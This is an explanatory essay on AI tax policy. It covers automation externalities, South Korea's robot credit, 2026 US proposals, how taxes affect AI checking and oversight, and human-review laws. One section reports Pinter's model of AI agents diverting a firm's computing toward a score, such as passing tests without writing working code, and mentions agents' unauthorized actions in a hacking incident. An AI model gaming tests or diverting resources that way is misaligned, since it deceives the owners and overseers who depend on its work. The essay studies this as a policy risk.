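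Under some conditions, the right policy is to subsidize AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with cognitive workers, such as accountants, and manual workers, such as plumbers. The government wants to transfer income from the better-paid group to the other. The amount it can transfer is limited because better-paid workers could work less, earn what the other group earns and receive the same favorable treatment.

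As long as cognitive workers are the better-paid group, AI helps with this problem. It competes mostly with them, so it narrows their pay advantage and they gain less from posing as lower earners. The optimal policy is then to subsidize AI and tax traditional machinery. If AI improves so much that cognitive workers' pay falls far enough for them to consider manual jobs, the incentive reverses. More AI then makes redistribution harder, so the government should tax it and subsidize traditional machinery. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, doesn't change the result.

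The paper determines only whether the government should tax or subsidize AI, not at what rate. Workers in its model also can't really change type, so an accountant never retrains as a plumber. Its practical suggestion is still useful, since a government could track whether office workers are moving into manual jobs instead of guessing from AI test scores.

### The demand that each firm ignores

Economists usually treat much of a dismissed worker's lost wage as a transfer to the firm or its customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that part of the loss is an externality, because dismissed workers are also customers of other firms.

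Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when an AI does it, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. Workers spend half their income on products from the sector they work in, and dismissed workers recover 30 percent of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. These proportions match an illustrative case in the paper. Each automated task then costs the sector

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

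in sales, where *w* is the wage, *η* is the share of lost income that workers recover, and *λ* is the share of income they spend in the sector.

Sales are spread evenly over the *N* firms in the sector, so the firm that dismisses the worker loses only *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest of the $35. With ten firms, it loses $3.50 and the other nine lose $31.50 between them. The firm dismisses the worker because the $70 it saves is more than the $3.50 it loses.

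Firms don't automate everything, because each further task is harder to hand over to AI. Suppose the cost of integrating the next task rises by $1 for every percent of tasks a firm has already automated. If the sector has very many firms, each can ignore its tiny share of the lost sales and keep automating until integration costs $70, at 70 percent of tasks. If all the firms could commit to maximizing their joint profits, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35 percent. In this case, competition leads firms to automate twice as many tasks as is efficient.

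Firms gain nothing from the extra automation. At 70 percent automation, for each task it started with, a firm saves an average of $49 on labor after paying for the AI, but spends $24.50 on integration and loses $24.50 in sales, so its profit is the same as if nobody had automated. At 35 percent, its profit would be about $6 higher per task. Workers are also worse off, because their average loss of income per task rises from $24.50 to $49.

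Even a firm that understands all this does best by laying off workers, whatever its rivals do. If it holds back, it gives up the savings and still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs. An agreement to hold back would therefore fail unless someone could enforce it.

The corrective tax charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose:

tax per automated task = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

The tax is $31.50 with ten firms and approaches $35 with very many. A monopolist would owe nothing, since it already bears the full loss. In the many-firm case, the $35 tax cuts the saving from automation to $35, and firms stop automating at 35 percent.

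In this model, a tax that takes a fifth of all profits doesn't change the most profitable level of automation. A universal basic income doesn't change it either, because the payment is the same whether or not firms automate. Retraining helps. If dismissed workers recovered 60 percent of their income instead of 30, the lost sales would fall to $20 per task, and the tax on automation could fall with them. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would add to demand and firms would do too little of it, so the government should subsidize it.

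The tax in this example adds $35 to a task that the AI does for $30, more than doubling the price of AI labor. If the AI were more productive, the tax would need to be even higher, because firms would also be automating to take customers from one another.

There are reasons to doubt a number like that. In the basic model, firms sell the same quantity however much they automate, so weaker demand only lowers the price. Buyers gain from the lower price, but the paper's measure of welfare adds up money incomes and profits without counting that gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge the problem in a version where AI raises output. The model also has no central bank or finance ministry to support spending when it falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply to critics of the model's simplicity that layoffs in one industry would hurt sales in others too, so a single-sector model understates the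 harm.

They don't claim that firms are already in the trap, which would require much larger and faster layoffs than have happened so far. One sign of it would be profits falling across an industry while its firms laid off many workers, since cheaper technology normally raises profits.

### Defining the tax and keeping the work at home

Korinek and Lockwood reach nearly the opposite conclusion about taxing business use. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.) Their answer depends on how far AI has developed. They argue that while people still do most of the consuming, governments should shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption, including AI services and tokens sold to consumers. Governments should not tax robots or computing, because that would discourage the investment that makes the economy richer. They compare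 a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

The proposed tax exempts business use because it would otherwise build up along the supply chain. If a designer, a manufacturer and a shop all use taxed AI, the final price includes three rounds of tax, and a company can avoid some of it by merging with its supplier.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems begin to run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn in data centers and power plants. Such companies would pay little in wages and show little profit, and hardly any of their output would reach human consumers, so the usual taxes would raise almost no revenue. Governments might then need to tax the systems' accumulation of resources directly. Korinek and Lockwood regard this scenario as hypothetical and advise governments to keep the option of such a tax open.

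Korinek and Lockwood disagree with *The AI Layoff Trap* mostly about whether layoffs impose costs that the firm ignores. If layoffs do impose such costs, a tax that exempts businesses misses the purchases that cause the harm. Otherwise, taxing business use of AI only makes production more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood mainly want to replace lost tax revenue, and their consumption tax works better for that purpose, though it would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

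Analysts also disagree about how much revenue needs replacing. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The nonprofit Windfall Trust estimates that job losses could cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15 percent in the worst case. Muresianu replies that labor's share of US net income has stayed around 70 percent since 1940 and that faster growth would raise revenue. That is a reasonable reading of the past, but the case for preparing is that AI may not follow the same pattern.

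Almost every design faces practical objections. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right think tank American Action Forum, asked Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" and made much the same point about tokens. A tax based on value avoids some of this problem because the tax office can start from an invoice, but it still has to separate AI from other products when a provider sells both in one subscription.

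Firms may also move the work abroad. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where customers use the tokens, so moving the servers abroad wouldn't avoid it. But a company could close its call center and buy the service from a foreign firm that uses untaxed AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest charging such imports at the border, as some governments do for carbon. The economist Spencer Bastani told Transformer that higher taxes on capital in general would need global coordination to stop capital from leaving. Bogenschneider disagrees, pointing out that high-tax countries already have plenty of investment and that companies which reinvest can deduct much of what they spend.

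Manufacturers face foreign competitors that are automating quickly. China installed more industrial robots in 2023 than the rest of the world combined, according to ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026). A country that taxed robots in its own factories could lose both the robots and the jobs around them. This is less of a worry for work that must be done near the customer, such as cleaning or nursing.

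### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea's 2017 decision to cut its tax credit for automated equipment was a mild test of the idea. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported that the change might slow automation. Starting in 2018, the credit fell from 5 percent of the purchase price to 3 percent for medium-sized firms and from 3 percent to 1 percent for large ones, while small firms kept their 7 percent credit.

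The government still subsidized robots, but less generously. A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on them now got back $3,000 instead of $5,000. The reduced credit was also easier to enforce than a real robot tax would be, because companies had to show that their equipment was on a list of automation goods to claim the credit, while under a tax they would have a reason to argue that it wasn't.

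*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) includes a study of the reform, written with four co-authors, that compares robot installations in Korean and Japanese industries before and after 2018. Korean installations fell by about 30 percent relative to Japan's. A second statistical method also showed a decline, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Within Korea, robot purchases fell more in industries where the cut affected more firms.

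A 30 percent drop is a strong response to a 2 percent increase in cost. Braun cites an earlier study in which companies cut investment by 17 to 20 percent after losing a tax break that, by Braun's calculation, is worth slightly less, so a large response has precedent. But at the same time, the new Korean government cut research credits for large firms and took two percentage points off a credit for safety equipment. Some of the drop may be due to those changes, or to companies expecting more tax changes.

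The effect on jobs is much less clear. An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reported that the affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only firms with easier access to money appear to have hired more people. Firms short of money invested less. Braun also cites separate work in which employment rose by 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won.

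Firms with easier access to money also improved their sales and profits relative to other firms, which suggests that the old credit had led them to buy robots they didn't need. That supports ending a subsidy, but is little help in deciding whether to also impose a tax. Companies may also respond faster to a tax on AI agents' tokens than to one on factory robots, because they keep a robot for years after buying it but can stop paying for tokens at any time.

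The debate has returned to South Korea, where the Korea Times column *Don't tax the robot* (2025) opposes both robot and token taxes. It also rejects the argument that these taxes are justified because job losses shrink demand.

### The proposals of 2026

US Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 7 with two colleagues. The press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on large AI companies, based on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The money would pay for a new agency that funds jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would start at 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue, and rise if unemployment exceeds 5 percent.

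Taxing revenue as well as tokens makes it harder for a company to avoid the tax by changing how it charges customers. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the bill would tax the company using the model, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That condition brings back the problem of proving why a company adopted AI. Because the tax is linked to unemployment, it would make AI more expensive in any recession, even one unrelated to AI.

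Casar says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage of automation. It can't save many at the starting rates, because the company with five clerks would pay about $1,500 a year, or 1 percent of what it saves by dismissing them. Most of the bill's effect on employment would have to come from the jobs that the new agency creates.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. It could raise a great deal, but it wouldn't directly change the price of an AI task because it doesn't depend on how much anyone uses AI. An earlier Sanders report called for taxes on automation technology and an end to full deductions for equipment. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants AI companies to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers, but hasn't settled on a mechanism. Senator Elizabeth Warren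 of Massachusetts would base a tax partly on the energy that data centers use. This resembles a compute tax and has the advantage that every data center has an electricity meter.

Gates now supports taxing both robots and AI tokens. He concedes that this would cause some inefficiency but thinks a richer society can afford it to keep people employed. The tax would exempt uses such as making medicine and education cheaper. The exemption is appealing, but it would reopen the argument over definitions, since the same model can tutor a student and replace a teacher.

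In April, OpenAI proposed higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly new taxes related to automated labor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Anthropic has discussed taxing tokens sold to end users, and taxing computing hardware and other resources if AI systems later become major consumers themselves. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. A tax on all such revenue would cover the AI labor that firms buy, which a tax on end users would mostly exclude.

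## What AI taxes do to checking and safety spending

Amodei's 3 percent tax would also apply when a firm uses one model to check another's work, which is one reason to doubt that taxing AI automatically makes it safer. A tax can fund public inspectors and reduce the amount of AI work that people have to oversee, but it can also make checking more expensive and push firms toward systems that outsiders can't inspect. There is little evidence on any of these effects. Studies of real taxes have mostly counted the machines firms bought rather than the errors firms caught, so the arguments on either side rest largely on economic models and reasoning about incentives.

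### Slower adoption while people learn

A tax on AI leaves fewer tasks to go wrong, though a firm that pays for checking task by task will check each remaining task as carefully as before. The tax also lets a fixed inspection budget cover a larger share of decisions. If a regulator can audit 1,000 of an industry's AI decisions each month, it covers 2 percent of 50,000 decisions but 2.5 percent of 40,000. Robot installations dropped after South Korea cut its tax credit, which is some evidence that price affects use, but Braun's study didn't examine how firms supervised the robots they still bought.

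A slower pace may also give people time to find out what goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

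Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one illustration, the initial chance is 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Ten quiet years would lower the chance to about 13 percent, and twenty to about 8 percent. The best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add riskier ones as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

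If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because the model assumes that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so waiting a few years gives up relatively little. The result applies only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. For sectors with smaller possible damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

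Firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct that. Per dollar of a sector's output, it should equal

*τ* = *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *d* / (*ρ* − *g*),

where *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage that the firm ignores is *d* per dollar of output each year, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g* is the new technology's growth rate. Suppose *d* is $1. With Acemoglu and Lensman's other numbers and growth of 2.6 percent, the tax starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 / 0.014, or about 36 cents per dollar of output. With growth of 3.8 percent, it starts at $2.50. A government that was slightly wrong about how fast AI will improve could therefore get the tax badly wrong.

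The right tax also differs between sectors, but a token tax charges everyone the same rate. A uniform tax delays adoption, but the firms that would suffer least from a disaster still adopt first, even if they would do the most damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox," in which less dangerous sectors may adopt freely and the others have to wait until a set date. The sandbox is closer to licensing than to a tax, and they find that combining it with a tax works better than either alone.

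The case for delay depends heavily on how people learn about harm. In the model, they learn as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers what happens if they can learn only by using it. For example, a hospital might not find out how a diagnostic system fails until it has used the system on thousands of patients.

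Suppose AI brings a benefit of $1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does $4 of harm in each. Money in the second period is worth 90 percent as much as money today. Full adoption loses an expected 20 cents in the first period, but it reveals whether the AI is harmful, which waiting would not. In the 70 percent of cases where the AI isn't harmful, people keep using it and gain another $1, which adds 63 cents to the expected value today. Adopting right away is therefore worth 43 cents. But if nobody could withdraw a harmful system, the second period would also lose money on average, and full adoption would lose an expected 38 cents in total.

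Delay therefore makes most sense for uses that are hard to undo and whose dangers researchers can study without wide deployment. A firm can easily cancel an AI that drafts its reports, but it may struggle to rebuild a claims department it closed five years ago. Gans also points out that a government that chooses delay has to make sure the learning happens. A tax doesn't fund research on the technology in the meantime unless the law directs the revenue to it.

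Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from waiting. They recommend a cap, rather than a tax, on how quickly a firm may scale up. The firm pays nothing below the cap, and regulators revise the cap as they learn more. The firm in their model is more willing than society to take risks and knows at least as much as the regulator. If such a firm chooses to go slower than the cap, society would want it to slow down too, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), likewise recommends a zero tax up to a hard limit, which keeps the developer as responsive as possible to new information.

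These results are about doing as well as possible in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn. A government with good information about harms might do better with a tax, but few governments have that information about AI. A speed limit also has problems, because somebody has to decide where to set it and how to enforce it.

### Taxing the tools that check AI

Firms can use AI to check AI, and these checks all use tokens. A second model can review the first one's output or write and run tests on it, and a reviewer can read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

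Suppose an AI agent uses 10 million tokens to write a program, and a second model uses 5 million to test and review it. A tax of $1 per million tokens comes to $15, but a firm that skips the review pays only $10. The earlier finding that a tax doesn't affect how carefully a firm checks each task depends on the firm paying the same tax whether or not it checks, which isn't true in this case.

The effect depends on the tax rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the firm caught 40 percent of errors. If AI did all of its checking, a 3 percent tax would lower that to about 39 percent. But the tax derived from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model added $35 to a task that cost $30. If the price of AI checking rose in the same proportion, the firm would catch only about 18 percent of errors. A tax large enough to keep people employed could therefore do much more damage to checking than one too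 small to save many jobs.

Human reviewers would limit the damage to checking, because a token tax doesn't apply to their wages. A firm can switch to a person where that person can check the work for about the same price as an AI. Supporters who want the tax to create jobs would welcome this. The switch is less likely for work such as reading millions of lines of code, where a person would cost far more than a model even after the tax.

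Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect that a tax on AI electricity use might lead developers to design models that give shorter answers. They count this as a success because the tax is meant to save electricity. But if developers also shorten the models' written reasoning, reviewers may have a harder time seeing how a model reached its conclusion. Some of the cuts would be harmless because a lot of long reasoning is padding, but the tax would apply equally to reasoning that reviewers need.

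Some commercial models also produce reasoning tokens that customers never see, which makes it harder for auditors to catch a provider that misreports its token count. Irwin and colleagues call for research on ways to estimate hidden reasoning from the questions and answers alone. They also suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a computer that can certify what code ran. These tools might also help safety inspectors, although a correct token count doesn't show that the answer was right. This kind of proof also costs money, and *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) suggests that high-stakes uses may be able to afford it, while consumer services that need quick responses may not.

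Exempting tokens used for checking would remove the tax on review, but firms could avoid tax by labeling other work as checking. With the exemption, the firm in the example would owe $10 on its program whether or not a second model reviewed it. If the first model instead wrote only a 1-million-token outline and the "reviewer" used the other 14 million tokens to turn it into a finished program, the firm would owe $1 on an unchecked program.

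A government could limit this by exempting no more than one checking token for every two taxed ones. The firm that uses 15 million tokens would then owe at least $10. The cap protects most of the revenue, but it doesn't guarantee any checking. A careless firm that uses 10 million tokens could mislabel a third of them as checking and cut its bill from $10 to $6.67. The exemption could instead cover only models that return a short verdict and can't edit the work. That would be harder to abuse, but it would exclude useful tools that fix the mistakes they find.

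Another option is to give a tax break to firms whose AI performs well on a public safety benchmark. Faivre and Cen see some promise in this because the tax would then fall most heavily on the worst systems. But they warn that firms may learn to score well without reducing the underlying risk much, so regulators would have to keep updating the benchmark.

### Paying for public oversight

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on AI can also help by funding AI regulators. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For 2027, NIST has requested $73 million, partly to expand the center.

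A 2 percent tax on $3.65 billion of AI sales would cover the whole 2027 request. A government that only wanted to pay for oversight could therefore set a rate far too low to affect most hiring decisions, and too low to do much harm to checking.

Revenue from an AI tax goes into the general budget unless Congress reserves it for a particular purpose, so it reaches oversight only if the law says so. The Casar bill reserves its revenue, but for a new agency that funds jobs. Faivre and Cen cite tobacco as a precedent for tying revenue more closely to oversight. Fees on tobacco companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate them, and a 2016 California measure put part of a higher tobacco tax into prevention programs in schools. These cases are good evidence that an industry can help pay for its own oversight, though they don't show how much the oversight improved.

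Earmarking makes it harder to move the money when needs change, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge. Congress could also cut NIST's ordinary budget by the amount the tax brings in, leaving the agency no better off. Even with more money, governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI experts.

If the money does pay for more inspections, it can make firms check more carefully. If better-funded auditors caught one in five missed errors instead of one in ten, the $3,000 fine in the earlier example could fall to $1,500 with the same effect, and more small firms could pay it. Public money can also fund shared testing tools that no company would pay for alone.

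None of this requires a tax on AI in particular, since an income tax could pay for the same inspectors. A tax is attractive partly for political reasons, because Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while many other bills need a supermajority to overcome a Senate filibuster.

### Moving AI out of sight

Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on a commercial AI model and could run a downloaded model on its own computers for $1.1 million. A 3 percent tax would add only $30,000 to its bill, so it would stay with the provider, but a 15 percent tax would add $150,000, so it would move the work in-house. The government would then collect nothing from the bank if the tax covered only purchases from providers.

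Moving the work in-house can also reduce oversight. A commercial provider may keep records of what an agent did, watch for misuse and cut off access if something goes wrong. After the move, only the bank has those records, so a regulator would have to get them from the bank. The bank's own reviewers may see more than before, because a downloaded model's reasoning doesn't have to be hidden from the firm that runs it. But a bank that bears only part of the harm from its errors has less reason than the public to look at what its reviewers find.

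Faivre and Cen warn that companies could avoid several kinds of AI tax. A tax on purchases through a provider's interface could encourage companies to develop AI internally, although Faivre and Cen doubt that a low tax would persuade many ordinary businesses to build a model from scratch. Downloading an existing model is much easier, however, so these businesses may still avoid the tax that way. If the government taxes purchases of computing instead, large firms can build their own data centers.

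A tax on data center electricity would also cover in-house systems, at least those within the country. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity use. But a company can avoid a state's electricity tax by running its models in another state or abroad, where the first state's regulators may have no power to inspect them. Because companies can avoid each tax in some way, Faivre and Cen conclude that governments may need more than one.

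Relabeling AI as ordinary software to avoid a tax would be especially harmful if safety law used the same definition of AI, because the company would also escape the safety rules. Separate definitions would be safer, since a firm that avoided the tax could still be inspected.

A well-designed tax could also make AI use more visible. Firms would have to report how much AI they use, and a safety regulator with access to those reports would know where to look first. Determining whether this benefit outweighs the avoidance requires evidence, and existing arguments are mostly based on how companies respond to other taxes. The risk of avoidance is probably small at the 2 or 3 percent rates in current proposals, and it grows as the rate approaches the cost of switching.

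### When AI agents divert capacity

In all of these examples, the AI made mistakes while doing its assigned work. Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, considers what happens when AI agents use a firm's computing capacity for something else.

In the model, the owner of a firm installs AI capacity and hands it to an agent. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a score that has no value to the owner. A coding agent, for instance, might try to pass a test without writing working software. The agent divides the capacity between useful work and raising the score, and Pinter calls the share spent on the score "diversion." The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity.

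Total diversion across all agents raises the chance of a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Pinter mentions the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reminder that unauthorized actions can affect other companies. Each firm's effect on the overall risk is too small to notice, so its owner ignores this externality when deciding how much capacity to install.

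Market prices somewhat limit how much capacity the agents divert. When they divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because the agents' objective is partly profit, they return some capacity to useful work. The shared risk has the opposite effect. A higher chance of a loss lowers the agents' expected profit but not their scores, so pursuing the score becomes relatively more attractive.

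With a single industry, owners install too much capacity as long as agents divert some of it and the feedback from risk isn't too strong. In one of Pinter's illustrations, the best level of capacity is 14 percent below the market level. A charge on capacity would then help because it leaves agents with less capacity to divert, even though it doesn't change the agents' goals.

The result can change when there are two industries, as Pinter explains using software and consumer devices. In the numerical example, agents in sector 1 (say, software) divert about 61 percent of their capacity, while those in sector 2 (devices) divert about 0.25 percent. With more AI capacity, the device industry produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then becomes more profitable for the software agents, so they divert less.

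The table gives Pinter's results for a small charge on each unit of installed capacity. The numbers are rates of change per unit of charge, starting from a charge of zero.

| Effect on | Charge on sector 1 | Charge on sector 2 | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in sector 1 | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Capacity in sector 2 | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
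| Human welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

A charge on both sectors reduces diversion and makes people better off. A charge on sector 2 alone increases diversion and makes people worse off, because it shrinks sector 2, whose growth was keeping sector 1's agents at work. It also moves a little investment into sector 1, where agents waste most of what they get. A charge on sector 1 alone works best, but charging the wrong sector would do harm, so a charge on both is safer when a government can't tell which is which.

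The benefit of a small common charge also extends beyond the specific example. Pinter tried 27 combinations of how strongly the agents in each sector value their scores, and the charge raised welfare in every one. Expanding sector 2 helps less reliably, and not at all if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

The gain is small, though. A common charge equal to 10 percent of the average cost of installing another unit of capacity is worth the same as a 0.047 percent increase in consumption, or about $28 a year for a household that spends $60,000 a year.

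These parameters are illustrative, so the table is not a forecast. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values for the one-industry version and collected twelve sets of answers. With those values, agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity, far below the 61 percent in the example, and the chance of a shared loss would be 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Some of the worst-case scenarios were much more dangerous, including two in which a loss was more likely than not. An AI model's guess about how AI agents behave is weak evidence, and Pinter says that setting different rates for different sectors would require precise calibration with real data.

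In another version of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. More verification doesn't always help. When every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, firms want more workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no shared risk. Extra verification also makes a loss less likely when the risk is shared, so its overall effect can be good or bad.

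Moving some spending from capacity to verification works better. Firms have a little less AI, but the agents put a larger share of it to use, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of a shared loss fall. A capacity charge that funded a verification subsidy would come close to this shift. The revenue from the charges in Pinter's table goes to households instead, and a flat token tax would also raise the cost of AI-based verification.

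## Laws that require human review, and who is liable when review fails

A charge on AI pays for checking only if the government spends the revenue on it. A human-review rule is more direct, because it requires the firm to pay for a person's time. How much time depends on the wording of the law. Khan sorts the state bills into four groups according to how much they leave to the person.

### Four kinds of review law

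The least demanding laws require only that a person take part. Virginia's HB 1642, in force since July 2025, forbids leaving critical criminal justice decisions to AI without "human involvement." It doesn't specify how long a judge should spend on a case after seeing a risk score, or what else the judge should read. Kentucky's 2025 law for public agencies is looser still, because whether a person must review a decision depends on the risk of the use.

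Khan's second group gives workers control of the tool, usually through a right to reject or change its output. California enacted a mild version, AB 1979, on September 30, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. California's SB 1011, a bill on AI in electric and gas utilities, is stronger, and had cleared two Senate policy committees by May. According to a California Legislature analysis, reviewers under the bill would need relevant expertise, enough time and data to evaluate the output, and "unimpeded authority to reject, modify, or defer implementation without adverse consequence." These requirements come close to defining meaningful oversight. An earlier version of the bill also banned performance targets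 that push workers to accept the model's recommendations, which would have addressed the problem that Robodebt's staff faced.

Laws in the third group require the person to evaluate the case independently. Khan's main example is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on September 30 and which takes effect on July 1, 2027. But the legislature weakened it after Khan wrote. In June, the bill told employers who relied primarily on software to discipline or fire someone to have a reviewer conduct an "independent investigation," as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) records. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), only requires a human to "corroborate the decision," and the human may do so with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output." (ADS stands for automated decision system.)

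Suppose a broken warehouse scanner wrongly records that a worker was idle for 50 minutes. An investigator who talked to the worker's supervisor would probably discover the error, but a reviewer who checks only the scanner log will see 50 idle minutes and can honestly report that the data support the score. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, but the reviewer has to look beyond the log to find this error.

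Employers may read the law more strictly than they have to. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm CDF Labor Law, says someone will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. But the statute lists these as examples of what the supporting information "may include." Firms that follow the advice will do something close to the investigation that the legislature removed.

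The last group of laws reserves certain tasks for people. Texas's SB 815, a 2025 law, forbids companies that review health claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly." An Illinois nursing bill from 2026 lists reserved tasks individually, including patient assessments, care plans and discharge decisions. California's new laws reserve less. AB 1979 bars AI from "independently" performing a licensed clinician's functions, which leaves room for AI to do most of the work and a clinician to approve it. Another law leaves similar room because it bars lawyers only from fully handing over core legal work such as drafting briefs, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

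### Europe's rules and New York's ban on displacing staff

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents, but in general it must then offer human intervention. A firm can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank clerk's final approval doesn't necessarily exempt the score.

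Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can understand their limits, notice failures, override the output and stop the system. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Nobody has to approve each output, except when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses are exempt.

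The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) criticizes Article 14 for assuming that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor, interpret and intervene in systems they may not understand. It also questions the assumption behind all these European laws that a person makes the process safer. People make mistakes too, and a law based on that assumption can preserve a bad practice because people carry it out, or block an automated one that works better.

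New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, combines human oversight of state agencies' use of AI with job protection. As passed, the act let agencies automate decisions on matters such as public benefits only under continuing review by trained people who could approve, deny or change the result. It also barred agencies from using AI in ways that take away employees' positions or reduce their hours or pay. Amendments in 2025 required the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems and retained the job protection.

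A ban on displacing workers lowers the added cost of human review. Suppose an office has ten caseworkers who work a total of 400 hours a week, and software takes over half of their work. The office can't dismiss five of them to save on wages, so it has 200 paid hours a week free for other work. If it makes 2,000 decisions a week, the staff could spend six minutes reviewing each one at no extra cost. An employer free to dismiss five caseworkers would have to weigh that review against their salaries. However, the ban doesn't require the office to spend the hours on review, and it gives the office less reason to buy the software.

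### How much work each decision takes

None of the enacted California review laws described here sets a minimum time per decision, so the table estimates the cost from what the reviewer must do. It assumes a reviewer costs $60 an hour. The times are rough guesses for an ordinary personnel or benefits decision.

| Form of rule | What the reviewer does | Assumed time | Added cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
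| Simple review | Reads the output and approves it | 2 minutes | $2 |
| Worker in command | Compares the output with the case, then accepts or changes it | 10 minutes | $10 |
| Corroboration from the system's data | Checks the records behind the score | 15 minutes | $15 |
| Independent investigation | Reads the personnel file and work samples, interviews a supervisor and a witness | 3 hours | $180 |
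| Reserved task | Does the whole task | As long as before | All of the labor that AI would have saved |

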